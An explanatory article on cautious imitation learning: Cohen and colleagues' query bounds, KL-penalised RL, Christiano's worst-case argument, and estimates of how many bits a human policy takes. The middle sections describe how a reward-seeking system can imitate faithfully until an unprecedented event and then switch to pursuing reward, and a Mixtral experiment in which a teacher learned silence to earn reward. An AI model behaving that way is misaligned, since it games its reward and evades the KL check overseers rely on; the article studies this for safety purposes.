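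Each member of the top set holds at least a fraction α of the running total, so the division magnifies errors by at most 1/α and squared errors by at most α^-2. The top set has at most 1/α members, so adding up their errors contributes another factor of 1/α, which gives α^-3. The numbers 24 and 12 in Theorem 1 are four times 6 and 3, because each member's error depends on two averages and squaring a difference can double the total.

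The subtraction probably makes the bound looser than necessary. When a policy has a very small share, the averages with and without it are nearly equal, and most of their error cancels, but the proof treats the two errors as unrelated.

For each action, the lowest probability comes from some member of the top set, so the proof has already counted its error. Subtracting each lowest probability from the human's probability for the same action and adding the results gives θ. The square of a sum of |A| numbers, one for each action, is at most |A| times the sum of their squares, so θ² is at most |A| times the sum of the squared differences. If the imitator saw every one of the human's actions, this would bound the sum of θ² by the right-hand side of Theorem 1.

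But the imitator sees the human act only when it queries. The proof therefore treats the entire history as one series to predict, including the clients' emails and the record of who chose each action. All the models give the same predictions for the emails, for when the imitator queries and for what it does on its own. They can differ only about what the human does after a query. The imitator queries with probability θ, so when θ is 0.1, a disagreement goes untested on nine steps out of ten on average. A disagreement of size θ therefore adds θ × θ² to the expected total, so the theorem limits the expected sum of θ³.

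In the restaurant simulation, w was 1/531,441 and Cohen and colleagues set α to 10^-14. The bounds on total expected squared error for a learner that sees every action of the human's would then be:

| Forecast | Bound | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes mixture | ln(1/w) | 13.2 |
| MAP with look-ahead | 1/w + ln(1/w) | 531,454 |
| Average of the n leading policies | 6/w + 3 | 3.2 million |
| Lowest probabilities in the top set | α^-3 · (24/w + 12) | 1.3 × 10^49 |

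With 17 possible actions, Theorem 1 bounds the sum of the cubed query probabilities by about 2 × 10^50, but the human answered only about 487 questions. Most of the gap comes from the factor α^-3, which is due more to slack in how the proof isolates each policy than to how much the imitator needs to ask.

### Why the imitator cannot simply act on the mixture

An imitator that drew its actions from the mixture would keep the logarithmic bound and would not need a top set. But with a small total error, it could still take actions that the human would never take.

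In the example with 1,000 sales policies, if the human shows the imitator after each client what they would have done, the imitator learns as fast as the mixture can. Its chance of holding the price is 999/1,000 with the first client, 998/999 with the second, and so on down to 1/2 with the last. The product of these chances is 1/1,000, so the imitator has a 99.9 percent chance of offering at least one discount, though the human never offers any. On average it offers 6.5 discounts to 999 clients. That would be a good record for a forecaster, but a terrible one for an imitator if a single discount could ruin the company.

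When α is at most 1/1,000, the cautious imitator never offers a discount on its own here and instead asks the human about all 999 clients. This doesn't settle whether a different cautious learner could ask less.

KL divergence makes the difference more precise, because it depends on which of two policies is acting. Solomonoff's theorem limits the divergence when the human acts, which penalises the mixture for giving too little probability to what the human does. If the mixture gives 1 percent to an action that the human never takes, the penalty per step is only about 0.01, because the other actions still share 99 percent. When the mixture acts, the divergence is infinite, because seeing that action once would prove that the human was not in charge.

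This matters for how developers train language models. They usually train a model to imitate human text first, and then use reinforcement learning to make it earn more reward. To keep the second stage from leading to bad behaviour, they penalise the model for its KL divergence from the original imitator, the *base policy*. They hope that a model close to a good imitation of people will also be close to people.

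*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen et al., UAI 2025) shows that a system can have a small KL divergence from a base policy that imitates a human and still have a large one from the human. This is possible because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule by which two towns that are each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other. If the base policy gives 1 percent probability to an action the human never takes, a system that copies the base policy exactly has zero divergence from it and infinite divergence from the human.

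### Simple behaviour after an unprecedented event

Solomonoff's proof gives a logarithmic bound on the mixture's errors, and its first step applies to every policy on the list, including the false ones. If a false policy has prior weight v, the mixture gives any series at least v times the probability that this policy gives it. So even if a system follows the false policy forever, its total divergence from the mixture will be at most ln(1/v).

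Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about systems that seek reward. They consider a Bayes mixture over all programs, with a simplicity prior, and an event that has never happened. For each program in the mixture, another behaves identically until the event occurs and then switches to pursuing reward. The second program is longer by the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward and the level of reward to aim for, plus a constant. If this comes to 50 bits, the second program starts with at least 2^-50 times the weight of the first. Both programs give the same probabilities until the event occurs, so data from before the event cannot change the ratio of their weights.

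When the event occurs, at least 2^-50 of the mixture's weight is therefore on programs that now pursue reward. A system that switches to pursuing reward in the same way incurs at most 50 bits of total divergence from then on, whatever the human would have done. Until the event, it can imitate the base policy faithfully, which adds no divergence and leaves its whole allowance for the switch.

More training data helps very little. It can only rule out events that have already happened, and new events with short descriptions keep happening. For example, the millionth email is unprecedented when it arrives, and "the millionth email" is a short description. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions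 despite enormous datasets.

The theorem concerns an idealised learner that no computer could run. As a partial test, the researchers trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher and rewarded it when a simulated student replied in a positive tone. They used total KL budgets of 10 and 20 *nats* (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 20 nats the teacher learned to say nothing at all. With 10 it moved some way towards silence, though the researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have such a teacher. The experiment supports the claim that a small budget is enough to switch to a simple, unhuman pattern. It does not test whether the best ways to earn reward are simple, since silence is simple for other reasons.

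Replacing KL divergence with *total variation distance*, which Cohen and colleagues also consider, does not solve the problem. Total variation distance is based on the differences between the probabilities that two policies give to the same events. With a limit on this distance, only the actions that are best for reward become more likely, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the human. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out anything to which the base policy gives zero probability.

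### The cautious imitator as a base policy

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the KL penalty from the cautious imitator because its probabilities never exceed the human's while the true policy is in the top set. Any system's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the human, so limiting the divergence from the imitator also limits the divergence from the human, even though KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

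The second client in the sales example shows the drawback of this. The table gives the divergence, in nats, of two systems that always take the same action.

| System | From the mixture | From the human | From the cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always offers the discount | 0.80 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Always holds the price | 0.60 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

A budget of 1 nat, measured against the mixture, would allow either system, although the human offers a discount only one time in ten. Measured against the cautious imitator, the same budget would allow neither, although the human nearly always holds the price. The system must then be able to refuse to act and, ideally, to ask the human. Once the human has held the price and policy A has left the top set, the divergence for holding the price falls to 0.22, and the system can go ahead.

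The protection depends on taking the lowest probability in the top set, and this step also brings α^-3 into the limit on queries. Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers might approximate the top set with a group of separately trained models. A model missing from the group would have no effect on the minimum, however much weight it should have had. Where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse the approximation unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities.

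More recently, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, handle unprecedented events without cautiously imitating the human. Their agent believes very large losses are possible, although its true rewards are never negative. After a long run of high rewards, it becomes wary of new schemes, and it hands control to a safe mentor whenever the value it predicts falls below a threshold. They prove that the agent's own policy never brings about an event with a short, checkable description before a mentor has done so. The agent also explores under a mentor's guidance less often over time. The guarantee covers the simple events on which the mixture is weakest, but it may not cover a harmful event that takes many bits to describe.

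## Must every cautious imitator ask this often in the worst case?

Theorem 1 is about one particular imitator, so it doesn't settle whether a better design could ask far less. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2021 that in the worst case any design needs a number of queries that grows like 1/w, even if the human is deterministic. The argument appeared in the online discussion of Michael Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, and Cohen accepted the conclusion.

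### A lone dissenter at every decision

Christiano imagines N policies, one of which is the human's, and N decisions, any of which could end in catastrophe. At each decision, one policy recommends a different action from all the others, and each policy is the exception once. The majority is right except when the human's policy is the exception. At that decision, the other N − 1 policies all recommend the same catastrophic action, and the imitator cannot identify this decision in advance.

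An imitator that always follows the majority therefore causes one catastrophe. Since the decisions all look alike, Christiano sees no option but to ask the human every time. If the policies have equal prior weights, w is 1/N, and the number of queries is 1/w.

Cohen replied that the policies are "not quite symmetrical", because partway through, the human's answers will have ruled out some of the false ones. This lowers the count only a little. Each answer rules out either the one policy that disagrees or all the others, so the imitator needs at most N − 1 answers, and about N/2 on average if the true policy is equally likely to be the one that disagrees at any decision. Cohen agreed that the dependence on w is "certainly no better than that" and added that the bound in the paper is worse.

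### What a small chance of error costs

A sales version makes the count easier to follow. The imitator starts with N equally likely policies. One holds the price for every client. Each of the other N − 1 offers a discount to a single client, a different one for each policy, and holds the price for everyone else. (In Poland and Hutter's example of policies that fail one at a time, a policy that started offering discounts never stopped.) The human may be following any of the N policies. With N at 4, the possibilities are:

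| Human's policy | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Queries if the imitator acts only on unanimity | Errors if it never asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never discounts | hold | hold | hold | 3 | 0 |
| Favours client 1 | discount | hold | hold | 1 | 1 |
| Favours client 2 | hold | discount | hold | 2 | 1 |
| Favours client 3 | hold | hold | discount | 3 | 1 |
| Average | | | | 2.25 | 0.75 |

An imitator that acts only when all surviving policies agree never makes an error, but it may ask N − 1 times. An imitator that never asks and always holds the price makes one error if the human ever gives a discount, which happens with probability (N − 1)/N.

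Neither Christiano nor Cohen calculated how a compromise between these two would perform, but the arithmetic is short. Until the imitator sees a discount, every answer it gets is "hold the price", so it can decide at the start which clients it will ask about if no discount appears. Let n be the number of those clients. The first discount it sees identifies the human's policy, and it can then stop asking.

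The imitator errs if the human's discount goes to one of the N − 1 − n clients it doesn't ask about, which happens with probability (N − 1 − n)/N. To keep this at or below δ, n must be at least N − 1 − δN. (Offering a discount without asking would be worse, because it is wrong under all but one of the N policies.)

If the discount goes to the j-th client it asks about, the imitator makes j queries. Under each of the remaining N − n policies it makes n. The average is therefore:

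expected queries = [ n(n + 1)/2 + n(N − n) ] / N = n(2N − n + 1)/(2N)

Since n is at most N − 1, this is always more than n/2. The result also holds for an imitator that chooses its clients at random, with n replaced by its average. So the expected number of queries is more than (N − 1 − δN)/2, which is about N/2 when δ is small and N is large. With 1,000 policies and a 1 percent chance of error, this lower bound is about 495.

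That figure is an average over all the humans on the list. A guarantee that holds for each human separately requires about twice as many questions. To be safe with a human who favours client 50, the imitator must ask about client 50 with probability at least 1 − δ, and likewise for every other client. Even a human who never gives discounts will then answer at least (1 − δ)(N − 1) questions on average, which is nearly 1/w.

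So no imitator can guarantee both a negligible chance of error and a number of queries proportional to ln(1/w) for every possible list of policies. For 1,000 equally likely policies, ln(1/w) is only about 6.9. Realistic lists may behave differently. Cohen called the example "pretty preposterous" and expected real observations to eliminate large groups of false policies at once.

### A finite count for deterministic humans

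When all N policies on a finite list are deterministic, there is a matching upper limit. An imitator that asks only when the surviving policies disagree eliminates at least one with each query, because the human's action must contradict at least one of them. It never eliminates the true policy, so it asks at most N − 1 times in total and never errs.

This procedure comes from earlier work on a different problem. *Knows What It Knows*, by Li, Littman and Walsh, introduced a framework for learners that must either predict accurately or say "I don't know", and that see the answer when they say so. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, by Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, gave nearly the same example as Christiano's about a decade before him. The learner sees binary strings, exactly one of which is labelled "plus". With 20-digit strings, a learner that may not err can end up saying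 "I don't know" 1,048,575 times, while one that may err once never has to say it, because it can predict "minus" until it is wrong.

Simple policies can also require N − 1 queries. Sayedi and colleagues show that this is the exact worst case if, whichever policies remain, one of them disagrees with all the others in some situation. Suppose the human gives a discount on every order above a certain size, and there are 1,000 possible cutoffs. If orders arrive from smallest to largest, each answer may rule out only one cutoff, and the imitator may ask 999 times. Ten well-chosen orders would be enough to identify the cutoff, because each answer could rule out about half of those remaining, but the imitator can't choose which orders it receives.

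With prior weights, the count for finite lists extends to infinite ones. At most 1/w policies can have a weight of w or more, since the weights sum to one. A designer who knows w can discard every lighter policy, leaving a finite list that still contains the true one. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, used this step in a sketch of an algorithm. For deterministic humans, this gives an upper limit of 1/w queries, about the same as the lower limit from the sales example.

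Without weights, there may be no limit on how often the imitator must ask. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, study a version of the example with infinitely many cases and at most one exception. They prove that a learner that may never err can be forced to abstain any number of times. If it may err once, it need not err or abstain in more than one round.

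The cautious imitator avoids endless asking here because it ignores policies with very little weight. Suppose the human's policy is never to give discounts, and it has prior weight 1/2. Rival policies that favour clients 1, 2, 3 and so on have weights 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and α is 0.001. The imitator asks about the first nine clients and then acts alone. The policies it ignores had a combined prior weight of about 0.001, which was the chance that ignoring them would lead to an error. The worst case of about 1/w queries requires many rivals with roughly the same weight as the true policy.

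### Why tolerating a few errors helps other learners

A learner that only has to limit its errors can keep them logarithmic in the number of hypotheses. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) shows that, with N deterministic hypotheses, a learner that follows the first surviving hypothesis on its list can make N − 1 errors, while one that follows the majority makes at most log2 N, because each error eliminates at least half of the survivors. For a million hypotheses, that is at most 19 errors. A query may eliminate only one hypothesis, because the human may act as all the others predicted.

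Sayedi and colleagues worked out what lies between the two extremes. For a million hypotheses, their limits are roughly as follows.

| Errors allowed | Limit on "I don't know" answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,414 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 126 |

Allowing the first error reduces the number of abstentions far more than allowing any later one. Suppose the learner abstains, answering "I don't know", whenever at least 1,000 hypotheses are in the minority, and otherwise follows the majority. Each abstention eliminates at least 1,000 hypotheses, so the learner abstains at most 1,000 times before its first error. That error leaves fewer than 1,000 hypotheses. The learner can then abstain whenever those disagree, which adds fewer than 1,000 abstentions and keeps the total below 2,000. Adjusting the threshold along the way reduces the total to about 1,414.

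An imitator cannot easily make the same trade. The learners in this framework are shown the right answer after every prediction, so they learn a lot from an error, but an imitator that acts without asking does not find out what the human would have done. Without restarts, a single error might also be the catastrophe that the queries were meant to prevent.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) studies imitators that restart and learn over repeated episodes. It shows that the number of episodes they need grows with the logarithm of the number of policies. The paper also gives an example in which choosing when to consult the expert can reduce this number by at most a logarithmic factor.

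### Humans who act at random

The finite count for deterministic humans has no equivalent for random ones. Suppose the imitator has two equally likely policies, the true one, which offers a discount with probability 0.50, and a rival, which offers it with probability 0.51. While both are in the top set, the query probability is 0.01. Each answer is weak evidence, because the human would often act the same way under either policy. If α is 0.01, removing the rival from the top set typically takes about 23,000 answers, spread over 2.3 million clients.

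If the rival's probability is 0.501 instead, removing it takes about 2.3 million answers, even though the prior weight of the true policy is still 1/2. So no formula that contains only w, α and the number of actions can bound the total number of queries. But the sum of the cubed query probabilities is about 2.3 in both cases. The closer rival takes a hundred times as many answers and a thousand times as many steps to remove, but the cube of the query probability at each step is a thousand times smaller.

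A learner can avoid this growth if it is allowed to ignore small differences. Diuk, Li and Leffler (2009), in *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning*, consider k weather forecasters who give probabilities of rain, one of whom is right. Each day the learner must either give a probability within ε of the right one or say "I don't know" and see whether it rains. They prove that the learner must say "I don't know" on the order of (k/ε²) · ln(k/δ) times in the worst case, where δ is the allowed chance of failure, and that no algorithm can beat this by more than a constant factor. In the worst case, the learner has to eliminate the false forecasters one by one, and needs many days of observations to eliminate each.

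*Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) gives the same limit for a Bayesian learner. The learner predicts with the Bayes mixture if every still-plausible model is close to the mixture, and asks otherwise. The worst case arises only when one model at a time differs from the mixture, much as in Christiano's example. With k equally likely models, w is 1/k, so the number of queries grows only slightly faster than 1/w.

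These earlier results do not replace Theorem 1, because they allow an error of up to ε at every step. Such a learner could keep giving a small probability to an action the human would never take. To keep the total chance of such an action below 1 percent over T steps, ε would have to be about 0.01/T. The limit on queries would then exceed 10,000 · k · T², which is useless when there are only T steps. The cautious imitator, by contrast, never takes such an action on its own while the true policy is in the top set.

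A 2016 wiki page on AI alignment, *Reliable prediction*, proposed using "knows what it knows" learners to predict how humans would answer questions. It warned that this kind of guarantee is hard to prove except for linear predictors and short lists of experts.

### Between 1/w and the fourth power

For random humans, the examples that force an imitator to ask require about 1/w queries, whereas the limit in Theorem 1 effectively grows as w^-4, so a large gap remains. With the 531,441 policies of the restaurant simulation, 1/w is about 5 × 10^5 and w^-4 is about 8 × 10^22.

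The examples above give no evidence that the fourth power is necessary. In the sales example with four policies and a 1 percent chance of losing the true one, Theorem 1 allows about 14 billion queries, but the cautious imitator makes at most three. With random policies, each rival that differs slightly from the truth adds roughly half of ln(1/α) to the sum of cubes before it leaves the top set. If N such rivals came up one after another, the total would be about (N/2) ln(1/α), which is again only slightly worse than 1/w.

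A few examples cannot rule out a worse one, and Cohen and colleagues say they do not know whether a better rate is possible. No later theorem seems to have narrowed the gap for an imitator that must be this cautious in a world without restarts.

Even if the gap were closed completely, the worst-case number of queries would still grow exponentially with the length of the description of the human's policy. Each additional bit would double the number of queries, instead of multiplying the limit by 16. A 38-bit policy could require about 275 billion answers, which would take a human more than 8,000 years at one per second.

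## How many bits does a human policy take, and what does the bound come to then?

Published estimates of the information in a person's brain, memory or language range from about ten million bits to about 500 trillion. None directly measures the description length of a human policy, but even the smallest is so large that Theorem 1 places no limit on how often a cautious imitator would query the person within a lifetime.

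### What the bits have to describe

The description length L counts the bits in the policy, not the bits in the actions it produces. Suppose a salesperson flips a fair coin for every client and offers a discount on heads. A record of a billion decisions takes about a billion bits, because nobody can compress fair coin flips, but the policy that produced them is a very short program.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call the structure a learner can extract from data *epiplexity*, and the part that stays unpredictable *time-bounded entropy*. L corresponds to epiplexity. A file of randomly generated passwords has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. When the researchers trained small models on web text, chess games and images, epiplexity made up a tiny fraction of the information in each. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was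 random, such as the exact values of individual pixels.

L also depends on the job. A program that copies the salesperson's movements has to describe how they walk, which a program that only answers their emails can leave out. If two policies agree on every history that can come up, they produce the same behaviour, and Theorem 1 holds with the prior weight of either one. So the relevant L is the length of the shortest program on the list that gives the right probabilities for this job over this period. A longer period may need a longer program, because more unusual cases come up.

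A limit on computing time can make the shortest program for a policy much longer. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned from only the rules of its games and a training method, both of which are easy to write down. "Train AlphaZero, then play as it does" is therefore a short description of its policy, but running it requires the whole training before the first move. An imitator limited to fast programs needs something closer to the finished network, which is large.

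The program may also need to be longer because the human knows things the imitator doesn't. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with a murder mystery. The writer can choose the culprit first and then plant the clues, but a reader has to work backwards from the clues to predict the culprit. Similarly, a salesperson may hold the price because the manager phoned that morning, but a policy given only the emails has to infer the call.

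They tested the idea with sequences of eight symbols, each generated from its own random table of probabilities. The model learned the most structure when it could see only part of the table, because it then had to read that part and estimate the rest from the sequence, although the program that generated the sequences never estimated anything.

Finally, L depends on what the description language already contains. If the language includes an English dictionary, a policy's description doesn't need to define the words. The estimates below assume very different amounts of background knowledge, which is one reason they differ so much.

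### Genomes and synapses

Two of the estimates come from counting parts of the body. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) starts with the human genome, which has about three billion bases. Each base is one of four kinds and so takes two bits, which gives about six billion bits in total, or less than a gigabyte.

Zheng and Meister consider this a vast overestimate of what people inherit, because it assumes that every base independently shapes the brain and that every possible genome would produce a working one. But as an estimate of L, it could be too low, because it leaves out everything a person learns. A genome also produces a brain only inside a living body, so a program that began with the genome would have to simulate that body's growth, which is far too slow for an imitator.

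They also count synapses, the connections between neurons. A brain has about 100 trillion of them, and specifying the strength of each takes about five bits, which gives 500 trillion bits. This assumes that any combination of strengths would make a viable brain, so it too is a large overestimate. Many combinations might also produce the same behaviour, which is all a policy needs to describe. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) reviews older calculations, which range from 10^13 bits, for the synapses of the cortex, to 10^20 bits, for all the nerve impulses of a lifetime, which are signals the brain sends rather than information it stores.

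In the online discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano put the prior weight of the correct model of the human at "probably less than" 2^-(10^14). That corresponds to more than 100 trillion bits, or about one bit per synapse, though he did not explain the number. Later in the discussion, he used models of a trillion bits as an example.

### What people remember and learn

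Other researchers start from behaviour. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much information people must hold in memory to perform as they do on tests. According to Mollica and Piantadosi's summary, one method treated each stored picture as a random code and converted accuracy at recognising pictures into 10 to 14 bits per picture. Another used a dictionary to estimate how many words Stanford students knew, and allowed 30 to 50 bits for each. Landauer's methods all gave estimates of about a billion bits.

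In reply to a published critique, Landauer said that the estimate concerned how much people remember and not their underlying capacities. A recognition test shows that someone remembers a client's face, but not how the memory changes what they offer the client. The policy being imitated has to include that effect, but it can leave out memories that never affect the job.

Mollica and Piantadosi estimate only what an English speaker learns about the language. For each kind of knowledge, they subtract a learner's uncertainty after learning from the learner's uncertainty before learning.

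| Knowledge | Best guess (bits) | How they estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 | 50 sounds at 15 bits each |
| Forms of words | 400,000 | 40,000 words and idioms at 10 bits each |
| Meanings of words | 12,000,000 | 40,000 meanings at 300 bits each |
| Frequencies of words | 80,000 | 40,000 words at 2 bits each |
| Grammar | 697 | Choosing the right structure for 111 textbook sentences |

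The total is about 12.5 million bits, with a range from 0.8 million to 41 million. Nearly all of it comes from word meanings. Mollica and Piantadosi treat each meaning as a small region in a 300-dimensional space and estimate that learning a word narrows the meaning's position by about one bit per dimension.

The lower estimate for meanings assumes that a child is born with all 40,000 concepts and only has to learn which word goes with which concept. There are 40,000! ways to pair them, so choosing the right one takes about 554,000 bits. This background knowledge reduces the number of bits needed by a factor of more than 20.

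For an imitator that writes emails, 12.5 million bits is probably too low. It leaves out which words tend to follow each other, how people use language to be polite or evasive, and what a speaker knows about other individuals. It also leaves out everything a salesperson knows about selling.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister are best known for the claim that human behaviour runs at about ten bits per second. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives ten bits a second. They find similar rates for experts memorising a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded (about 12), a champion memorising a deck of cards (18) and people playing Tetris (7).

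The figure of one bit per character is approximate. It dates from Claude Shannon's work in 1951, and *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports that the number of bits per character keeps falling as a model sees more of the preceding text. The rate also covers only differences that matter to the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that hitting a key slightly harder or blinking between keystrokes does not count, because neither changes the text.

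Adding up these bits over a lifetime would be a poor way to measure the size of a policy. A typist copying a manuscript produces ten bits a second, but those bits come from the manuscript, and the policy "copy the page" takes few bits to describe.

Zheng and Meister instead use the rate to estimate the most a person can learn. Someone who took in ten bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would acquire about 30 billion bits. Adding the genome brings this to about 36 billion, so they conclude that the brain's synapses could hold roughly 10,000 times as much as the brain ever needs to store.

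This total is too high in one respect, because nobody learns at full speed all the time or remembers everything. It would be too low if people absorbed a great deal without noticing, but Zheng and Meister know of no convincing proposal for how that would work, and they argue that the known cases involve very little information. For instance, kittens raised among vertical stripes develop differently wired brains, but they learn only about two bits of information about the angles of lines.

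### Language models

Language models offer another comparison, because researchers can measure how much information a model contains. The simplest way is to multiply the number of *parameters*, the adjustable numbers inside the model, by the bits needed to store each one. The result is usually too high, since a large network may have many parameters that it hardly uses.

*Prequential coding* avoids counting parameters. A sender transmits a text to a receiver, and both start with the same untrained model. The sender encodes each piece using the model's current predictions, the receiver decodes it, and both then train their models on it in the same way. Better predictions give shorter codes, so the number of bits per piece falls as training goes on.

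Suppose sending the whole text takes five million bits, and the finished model could have encoded it in four million. The receiver began without the finished model and ended up with it, so the extra million bits are a rough upper limit on the information in the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) makes this more precise by proving that, apart from a correction term, the number of extra bits is at least the trained network's description length. Its code gives short descriptions to the networks that the training method tends to produce.

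Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, applied the method to Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. For a model with N parameters, they found about 600,000 × √N bits. At 12 billion parameters that is about 66 billion bits, more than the 48 billion needed to store the parameters at four bits each. The prequential figure should become the smaller one somewhere between 20 and 30 billion parameters. If the formula held up to a trillion parameters, it would give about 600 billion bits, close to Christiano's example.

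These estimates are probably too high. In their 2026 paper, Finzi and colleagues find that prequential coding typically gives a figure several times larger than a tighter method, in which one model learns from data generated by another. They also show that the amount of structure has no fixed limit as long as data keeps arriving. With a typical learning curve for text, the most structure a learner can extract from a dataset grows as the 0.72 power of the dataset's size, so ten times as much text raises that maximum about fivefold.

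A language model is also only a rough stand-in for one person. It covers the writing of millions of people, most of which a salesperson's imitator would never need, but has no information about that salesperson's history with each client. Theorem 1 also requires the true policy to match the person's action probabilities exactly, which a language model doesn't do for anyone.

It might still serve as background knowledge. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a narrower task, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) recommends prequential coding for measuring it. Starting the count from a general model of human writing would leave only the extra bits needed to describe a particular person. There would surely be far fewer than 66 billion of these, but still too many for Theorem 1. Even if the language already contained a perfect model of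 each of the eight billion people alive, specifying which of them is the demonstrator would take 33 bits.

### The bound over a lifetime

Suppose the imitator chooses between two actions, and the designer accepts a 1 percent chance of losing the true policy from the top set. The caution parameter α must then be 0.01w. The limit S on the sum of cubed query probabilities becomes:

S = 2 · (0.01w)^-3 · (24/w + 12) = 48,000,000/w⁴ + 24,000,000/w³

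For small w, this is about 48 million times w^-4. It is at least 72 million, even if the designer is already certain of the true policy and sets w to 1. The limit on queries by a given time is informative only once the number of steps exceeds S. A salesperson's career is too short for that, since someone who answers 50 emails a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years makes only 500,000 decisions.

A more generous example is a person who makes one decision every second, day and night, for 60 years, or about 1.9 billion decisions. That number exceeds S only if w is above 0.42, which means L is below about 1.3 bits. For a one-bit policy, meaning one of two that the imitator considers equally likely, S is 960 million, and the theorem guarantees that the human makes no more than 80 percent of the decisions on average. For a two-bit policy, S is already about seven times the number of decisions, so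 the theorem sets no limit on the human's share.

If the human's policy takes 19 bits, like the policies in the restaurant simulation, the imitator would have to run for about 10^23 years before the limit excluded anything. With the catalogue of everyone alive, S would be about 2 × 10^47.

The next table applies three formulas from earlier sections to the estimates above. The first is the limit on the mixture's total squared error when it sees every human action. The second is 1/w, roughly the number of queries any imitator needs in the worst cases if it must almost never err. The third is S, again with two actions and α = 0.01w.

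| Basis of the estimate | L in bits | ln(1/w) | 1/w | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two equally likely policies | 1 | 0.69 | 2 | 10^9 |
| Policy in the restaurant simulation | 19 | 13 | 5 × 10^5 | 4 × 10^30 |
| Knowledge of a language | 12.5 million | 8.7 million | 10^(3.8 million) | 10^(15 million) |
| Landauer's estimate of memory | 1 billion | 690 million | 10^(300 million) | 10^(1.2 billion) |
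| Genome | 6 billion | 4.2 billion | 10^(1.8 billion) | 10^(7.2 billion) |
| A century of learning at full speed | 30 billion | 21 billion | 10^(9 billion) | 10^(36 billion) |
| Language model with 12 billion parameters | 66 billion | 46 billion | 10^(20 billion) | 10^(79 billion) |
| Christiano's example of a large model | 1 trillion | 690 billion | 10^(300 billion) | 10^(1.2 trillion) |
| Synapses | 500 trillion | 350 trillion | 10^(150 trillion) | 10^(600 trillion) |

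At these sizes, neither the choice of estimate nor the constants in the theorem matter much. For a billion-bit policy, S has about 1.2 billion digits, and the factor of 48 million accounts for only eight of them. Making a million decisions per second instead of one would add six digits to the number of decisions. Even a proof that reduced w^-4 to 1/w would leave a number with 300 million digits. Over 60 years of one decision per second, a limit of 1/w queries would be lower than the total number of decisions only for policies shorter than 31 bits, which is less than the 33 bits needed to identify one living person.

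Only the mixture's logarithmic limit is anywhere near the length of a life, and it is still loose. For a billion-bit policy, it allows a total squared error of about 690 million. At one step per second, a forecaster with a squared error of 1 at every step would take 22 years to reach that limit. A forecaster that learned nothing about a deterministic human, and always gave each of two actions a probability of 0.5, would have a squared error of 0.5 per step and take 44 years, so the limit barely rules out a lifetime without learning. The limit is much more informative for a policy of 12.5 million bits, where the same forecaster would reach it after about 200 days. But it applies only to forecasting errors, and an imitator that acted on those forecasts could still do things that the human never would.

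### Why the simulation needed only 487 queries

The imitator need not ask constantly even when the upper limit excludes nothing, because the limit has to hold for every list of policies that gives the true one a weight of w, including lists designed to make learning as slow as possible. Two people whose policies are equally long get the same S, even if one policy's rivals all fail at the first client and the other's fail one at a time over a million years.

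In the restaurant simulation of Cohen and colleagues, S is about 2 × 10^50, but the imitator queried only 487 times per run, give or take about 53, without losing a client.

Each client quit if any other set of tastes explained the recommendations so far more than 100 times better than the client's own tastes did. A client who always wanted a Michelin star would leave after a single restaurant without one.

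The imitator was also more cautious than it needed to be. With α at 10^-14, Theorem 2 limits the chance of ever dropping the true policy from the top set to about five in a billion. A thousand steps into one run, one policy had nearly all the posterior weight for the second client, and it gave a certain combination of restaurant features a probability of 2/9. Another policy, with roughly one four-millionth of that weight, gave it 1/9. That policy was still in the top set, so the imitator would choose the combination on its own only half as often as the leading policy recommended, and would make up the difference by asking.

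The imitator needed only a few hundred queries because each answer gave evidence against many rivals at once. A rough calculation gives nearly the right number. A rival leaves the top set when the evidence against it reaches about 10^14 to one, or 46.5 bits. Suppose a client wants some feature two-thirds of the time, and the rival predicts one-third. A yes doubles the odds against the rival, and a no halves them, so each answer adds a third of a bit on average, and reaching 46.5 bits takes about 140 answers. The same answers test all four features for that client, so three clients need about 420. The slowest feature for each client usually takes longer than average, which probably accounts for most of the difference from 487.

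By this reasoning, the number of queries grows in proportion to log(1/α). Lowering α from 10^-14 to 10^-28 would roughly double the number but multiply S by 10^42.

The same calculation extends to an agency with 300 clients. Each client's tastes take 6.3 bits to describe, so the whole policy takes about 1,900 bits, and S is about 10^2,300 with α at 0.01w. The imitator needs about 1,900 bits of evidence against each rival, because w is much smaller and α has to stay below it. At a third of a bit per answer, that is about 5,700 answers per client, or 1.7 million in all. This is a lot of work for the human, but the number of answers grows roughly with the square of L, not exponentially.

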